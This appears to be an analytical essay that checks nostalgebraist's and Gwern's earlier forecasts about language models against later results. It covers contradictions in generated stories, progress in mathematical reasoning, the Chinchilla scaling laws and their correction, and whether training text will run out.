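In the 2021 essay, nostalgebraist used a GPT-3 sample to predict what GPT-4 would still get wrong. The sample starts as a Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film, drifts into an invented plot in which the headmaster, Dumbledore, dies and later turns up in a hospital wing, and ends as a gushing film review. With GPT-4, nostalgebraist wrote, Dumbledore would "die and be reborn a little less often", but it would still happen. In the comments they explained that they meant contradictions within a single context window, the text a model can take into account at once.

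Gwern had described the same kind of mistake in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Confusion about whether a character is alive barely raises a model's average loss, but the model must eliminate such errors to predict text as well as a person does. Gwern therefore saw them as the remaining gap between models and human understanding, whereas nostalgebraist saw a permanent flaw that would only become rarer.

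*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find the contradictions. GPT-4o made 0.711 errors per 10,000 words and GPT-5 made 0.113. GPT-4o's stories averaged only 1,241 words, so both models made about one error in every eleven stories. The study did not test the original GPT-4 or count resurrections separately, and its automatic checker may have missed some errors. Still, if GPT-4o contradicted itself this often, GPT-4 very probably did so at least sometimes.

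Models do much worse when someone tries to make them fail. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate interactive stories based on 100 films, while a second model played a character who tried to skip ahead in the plot or test the limits of the story's world. Each game ended at the first contradiction or other breach of the rules. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, completed 20 turns without a breach in only 42% of games.

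The forecast was therefore almost certainly right, but it was also very safe, since a single resurrection would confirm it. nostalgebraist also made a riskier claim, that larger models would fall less often but "exactly as hard". The examples in *Lost in Stories* look milder. One story calls a patient Michael Johnson in his medical file and Robert Wilson on his identity card, which is a bad slip, but the story does not turn into a film review.

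### Abstract reasoning

nostalgebraist expected larger models to become better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, to remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". The models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, or even GPT-2.

They gave their reasons in a long reply to janus. They thought transformers mostly store huge numbers of texts in compressed form and average over the ones that resemble the input. janus had found that GPT-3 could sort five numbers 28% of the time when asked in plain English, and 76% of the time when the prompt looked like Python documentation. nostalgebraist took this to mean that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure, only a blurred memory of many programming tutorials. They expected that large enough models would have to learn real reasoning or stop improving, but that with so much left to memorise,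 this would not become apparent for a long time.

Five years later, this forecast is wrong. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had written one before.

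Alpöge and Claude share the credit for that result. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A second result is harder to attribute to human guidance. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Under the exponential time hypothesis, any method needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refutes the hypothesis by giving a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis that month, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) described in *The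 Exponential Time Refutation*.

### Does this count against nostalgebraist's view of scale?

These proofs are evidence against nostalgebraist's forecast that little would come of the models' reasoning. They are less useful for judging step four, because we can't tell from them how much came from size alone. Nostalgebraist was writing about larger language models, while the systems of 2026 also depend on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning.

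The defence also conflicts with nostalgebraist's own account of how to test a model. Reinforcement learning was one of their ecological methods for getting a model to show what it can do. They doubted that it mattered whether such training changed the model's parameters, since adjusting a small subset of them worked about as well, which suggested that training only brought out what the model already knew. By that reasoning, a model that proves theorems after reinforcement learning had much of the ability beforehand. It may well be that developers now use far more of this training and that it teaches new skills, but then success after training no longer shows what pretraining achieved, and the ecological test loses much of its point.

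GPT-4 is cleaner evidence, since OpenAI released it before models trained for long reasoning. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* checks its author's forecast of GPT-4's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The forecast, derived from an estimate of the loss, was about 80%. GPT-4 got 86.4%, roughly double GPT-3's score. RLHF explains little of GPT-4's performance on exams of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. nostalgebraist could object that many exam questions reward recall. Even so, one feasible increase in scale improved performance a great deal, which is the claim in step four.

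The next increase in model size brought smaller gains. By December 2024, Anthropic's Jack Clark had conceded, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He added that methods like those behind OpenAI's o3, which use more computing power after training, were keeping progress going. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of larger pretraining on its own. OpenAI called it its largest model yet and did not train it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published these scores, in per cent, in *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), with o3-mini as the small model trained to reason.

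| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 knew much more than GPT-4o and o3-mini. At mathematics, it was clearly better than GPT-4o but far behind o3-mini. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of any of the three models and also gave GPT-4.5 some new fine-tuning. It still suggests that pretraining alone would have been a slow and expensive way to reach the results of 2026. nostalgebraist was wrong about step four for GPT-4 and closer to right for GPT-4.5.

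A better case for nostalgebraist's foresight is a 2020 comment that transformers would need "more effective ways of querying them". Training a model to reason at length is arguably one such way. In the reply to janus, they went further and described their own thinking as a game between a "babbler", which produces arguments much as GPT does, and a "critic", which throws most of them out. They argued that GPT had no critic and could detect a bad argument only after writing it, when there was "no going back".

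This was a good description of what was missing. But nostalgebraist expected the critic to be a separate program with a language model inside it, and doubted that a transformer would develop one internally. Reasoning models do much of the critic's work within a single stream of text, where they can't erase a bad argument but can write that it is bad and start again.

### Gwern by the same standard

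Gwern's record also has misses. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern called it "both possible and useful" to build models with trillions of parameters. That was right for one generation of models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and the leading models at the end of 2024 at about a tenth of that. Gwern also expected benchmarks like Winogrande, the pronoun test, to be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, against about 94% for people, so that prediction was roughly on course.

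In the essay, Gwern projected that a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would lower the loss from 1.73 to about 1.24, but made no forecast of what abilities this would bring, writing "I don't know." dxu had criticised nostalgebraist for leaving the same kind of question unanswered.

Gwern's view of the industry was mixed. In the essay's introduction, Gwern wrote that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. Later in the essay, Gwern asked whether it might, leading to models a hundred times larger that learn from video and act as agents. In October 2025, Gwern answered that question with an added note, "Roughly, yes", which counts against the forecast in the introduction.

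*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, is easier to score because it gives forecasts for the next two years, many of which Gwern later annotated.

| Forecast | Gwern's later note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access | "the most important wrong prediction" | Wrong |
| Video generation will be the next field to fall | None | Largely right |
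| Someone will get around to generating music | The companies Suno and Udio did | Right |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Not yet proven; researchers moved on | Not confirmed |
| Neural networks will overtake older methods on tables of data | "Largely true", though specialists deny it | Disputed |
| PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, will remain the largest dense model | None | Holds for models of published size |
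| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, may generalise remarkably | Unknown; Google ended the research | Untested |

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so the PaLM forecast does not conflict with the much larger models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

Gwern's worst error resembles nostalgebraist's. Both wrote in 2022, and neither expected a chatbot to bring these models into general use. Gwern excused the miss by saying that nobody can predict such a "Sputnik moment", but had forecast quite definitely that large companies would keep their models behind the scenes.

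On reasoning, Gwern did much better. In the 2022 essay, Gwern predicted at least one surprise and suggested it might come in mathematics, where automated theorem proving "may be near a phase transition". In July 2024, two months after Gwern's two-year period ended, Google DeepMind (2024) announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems.

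## Was nostalgebraist right that data would limit scaling?

In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), nostalgebraist argued that developers were running short of text for training larger models. The post took its numbers from a March 2022 DeepMind paper, which found that the largest language models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Gwern had been calling for models with trillions of parameters, but the DeepMind result suggested that the money would often be better spent on more text. nostalgebraist had come close to this conclusion in 2020, starting from a contradiction in OpenAI's scaling laws.

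### The argument in 2020

According to OpenAI's first scaling laws, developers should use most of any extra computing power to train a larger model. With ten times the computing power, they should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI followed this plan for GPT-3.

Later that year, in *the scaling inconsistency*, nostalgebraist explained why OpenAI's plan could not work forever. One law gave the lowest loss a developer could reach with a given amount of computing power. Another gave the lowest loss a model of any size could reach with a given amount of text, however long it trained. Under the plan, the amount of text grew slowly while the loss fell quickly, so at some point beyond GPT-3 the loss predicted by the first law would be lower than the minimum given by the second.

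A second OpenAI paper suggested an explanation, which nostalgebraist found convincing. A larger model learns more from a piece of text the first time it processes it. Making models larger is therefore a good use of computing power while they still miss most of what can be learned from the text, but no model can learn more than the text contains. nostalgebraist compared the text to a quarry, where better machinery gets the stone out faster but only a bigger quarry contains more stone. They expected developers to start using less of their extra computing power to make models larger and more of it to train them on additional data.

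They also doubted that the supply of training text could grow much. They put all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion tokens, and wrote that it "might as well be" all the text in the universe. If the argument was right, text alone would not improve models much beyond GPT-3, and a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from other media, such as images.

### What the Chinchilla paper found

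Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways:

1. They trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and picked the one with the lowest loss at each level of computing power.
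2. They fixed the computing power at nine levels and varied the size. At each level the loss fell and then rose again as the models got larger, and the lowest point showed the best size.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to all the results.

All three methods indicated that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore make each about 3.2 times larger. For models of this scale, the first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter. By the first method, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what OpenAI had used.

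Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training. OpenAI had used the same schedule for every model and taken some measurements partway through, before the learning rate had come down, so short training runs looked worse than they should have. This exaggerated how much text small models needed and made the need for text seem to grow more slowly with computing power than it does. Many of OpenAI's test models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

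DeepMind then tested the new advice. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Using the same amount of computation, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of academic questions, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, and it beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. The team had also switched to a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, but that probably does not explain why a model a quarter of the size did better in almost every subject.

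The 2020 post therefore anticipated the main idea, but it was wrong about when the change should come, because nostalgebraist had accepted OpenAI's plan as sound up to GPT-3. The Chinchilla results show that GPT-3 was already far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The post was also wrong that training on text could bring little further improvement, since Chinchilla improved a great deal without learning from images.

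### The formula and its correction

The formula from the third method is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss. The first number estimates the entropy of text. The second term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training data. For GPT-3 the size term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.25, so about 80% of the loss that OpenAI could have removed came from a shortage of text.

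The formula's size term is zero for an infinitely large model. Such a model, trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, would reach a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. So according to the formula, no increase in size could have made up for GPT-3 having less training text than Chinchilla.

That comparison does not hold up. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the points on a published graph and fitted the formula again:

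L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two faults in the original. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as they later confirmed. The faulty formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, which did not match their other two methods. The corrected one recommends about 20. These are the losses that each version predicts:

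| Model | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |

With the correction, the infinitely large model beats Chinchilla. Undoing the rounding is enough to reverse the order, giving the infinitely large model a loss of 1.914 against Chinchilla's 1.921. This affects nostalgebraist's 2022 post. Besiroglu and colleagues pointed out that the post used the original values to illustrate the idea that text was running out.

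But the correction doesn't change the practical advice. GPT-3's data term is still more than twice its size term. Doubling its training text would have lowered the loss by 0.030, while doubling its size, which would have used the same computing power, would have lowered it by 0.013. Chinchilla still beats Gopher.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined another possible weakness, which is that the sizes DeepMind reported for its models differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by their designs. They repeated the analysis with three different ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but not the advice to increase model size and training text together. Adding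 the same number to every count did more harm because it made the best ratio rise or fall with computing power.

The ratio is less certain for very large models. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow it to between 4 and 40. Chinchilla's formula may not be the best one either. On one collection of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) had less than half its error when predicting the loss of larger models or models trained on more text.

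nostalgebraist was still right about the models of 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes GPT-3 and Gopher as very large models trained on too few tokens.

### How much text was there?

The 2022 post also estimated how much good text existed. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) reports that nostalgebraist found too little to train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla in the recommended way. A model of that size would have 112 billion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need a little over 2 trillion tokens.

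Villalobos and colleagues made their own estimate of the supply of high-quality text, which they defined as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or votes from readers. They added up books, scientific papers, public code and filtered web pages, and got about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Because datasets were growing by more than 50% a year, they expected developers to use up this supply before 2026. They estimated that there were between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words of lower-quality text, and expected it to last until at least 2030.

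They also estimated that Common Crawl held about 96 trillion words, so nostalgebraist had been far off in 2020. The 410 billion tokens in nostalgebraist's post were only the filtered portion that OpenAI had prepared for GPT-3.

Training sets grew about as fast as Villalobos and colleagues had predicted. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives token counts for two openly available 2024 models, OLMo-7B and Meta's Llama 3. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) gives the count for a small model from May 2026.

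| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |
| OLMo-7B (2024) | 7 | 2.46 | 351 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 | 15 | 214 |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | 12 | 10.6 | 883 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 750 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Chinchilla. Some of those tokens may be repeats or lower-quality text, but nostalgebraist's limit of 1.6 times was clearly much too low.

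A token is usually about three-quarters of a word, so 15 trillion tokens is roughly 11 trillion words. By 2024, Meta was training on about as much text as Villalobos and colleagues had thought good enough to use, so their forecast for that year was close. But it turned out that the supply of good text could grow, and they had mentioned that developers might find better ways to pick out the good parts of low-quality sources.

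In a 2024 revision of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues expected that between 2026 and 2032 models would use up all public text written by people. Private messages and closed social networks might hold another 2,000 trillion tokens, but using them would raise obvious privacy objections and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

The table also shows that developers no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power spent on training, but it leaves out the computing power needed to run the model afterwards. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for users. The developer can save 28% of the total computing power by training a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times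 as much text. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that this calculation used the faulty formula, so the exact numbers are doubtful. The general point is still sound, and training smaller models on more text makes text run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that it would bring their dates forward by one or two years.

### Repeating and replacing text

A shortage of new text would matter less if developers could train on the same text several times. The Chinchilla formula assumes a single epoch, or one pass through the dataset, and so does any forecast that takes its numbers from the formula.

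Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to test how repeating training data affects performance. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. The model trained on repeated data had only 0.5% higher loss. Further repetition helped less, and the gains faded quickly after about 16 epochs.

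They described this with a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of new text that would have been just as useful:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four epochs means three repeats, which helps about as much as training once on 3.7 times U different tokens. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 times U, and no amount of repetition gives more than 16 times U. If nostalgebraist had been right that there were only about 2 trillion good tokens, developers could still have trained on them four times and got the benefit of about 8 trillion. The models in the study were small, so this is an extrapolation.

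Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing some of the ordinary text with Python code. At best, the code helped as much as doubling the ordinary text would have, even though they tested the models only on tasks in ordinary language. In the comments under the 2020 post, one participant had argued that large collections of code would help models with code and little else. Another replied that GitHub, where programmers share their work, also contains a great deal of discussion and knowledge about the world. The result favours the second view. Code has since become a large part of some training sets. Its share of Mellum 2's training data rose from 23% to 59% during training, which means at least 2.4 trillion tokens of code, including any repeats.

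*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how to train language models with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Its best method trains on the text many times, limits overfitting (learning details that do not carry over to new text), and combines the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, this matched what the standard method would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. A single model trained to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of the size. The study predicts similar savings for larger datasets, but Llama 3's training set is 75,000 times larger than the one used in the study.

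Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues noted that this might make the supply of data almost infinite, but they did not know how useful it would be or what it would cost. By 2024 they considered it one of the most promising ways around the shortage, though they admitted their case was mostly qualitative. One danger is that a model will learn another model's mistakes. This is easier to avoid in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer.

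### Did the shortage stop progress?

Reinforcement learning uses such checks. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and the developer rewards the correct ones. The developer needs problems and a way to mark the answers, but no new text showing how to solve the problems. The lead of o3-mini over GPT-4.5 in mathematics suggests how much this method can achieve.

Reinforcement learning still depends on human text, because it starts from a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens. It works best where answers are easy to check. It is hard to say how much of the progress since 2024 comes from reinforcement learning, because the leading companies publish little about their training. But a shortage of text did not stop progress, since the models of 2026 can prove famous conjectures.

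A shortage of text may still have slowed pretraining. Larger models were bringing smaller gains by the end of 2024, as one would expect if text were running out. But under the corrected formula, gains from more text would have shrunk even with an unlimited supply. Increasing GPT-3's training text tenfold, from 300 billion tokens to 3 trillion, would lower the loss by 0.075, while going from 15 trillion to 150 trillion would lower it by only 0.018. A small fall in loss can still matter, as Gwern argued, but each one takes much more text than the last.

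For some models, the formula gives the opposite of nostalgebraist's diagnosis. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, Llama 3 has a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.032, though the original formula makes them about equal. This is a rough calculation, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens and Meta used different text. But it suggests that by 2024 a larger model would have helped more than extra text. Meta had kept the model small to make it cheaper to run.
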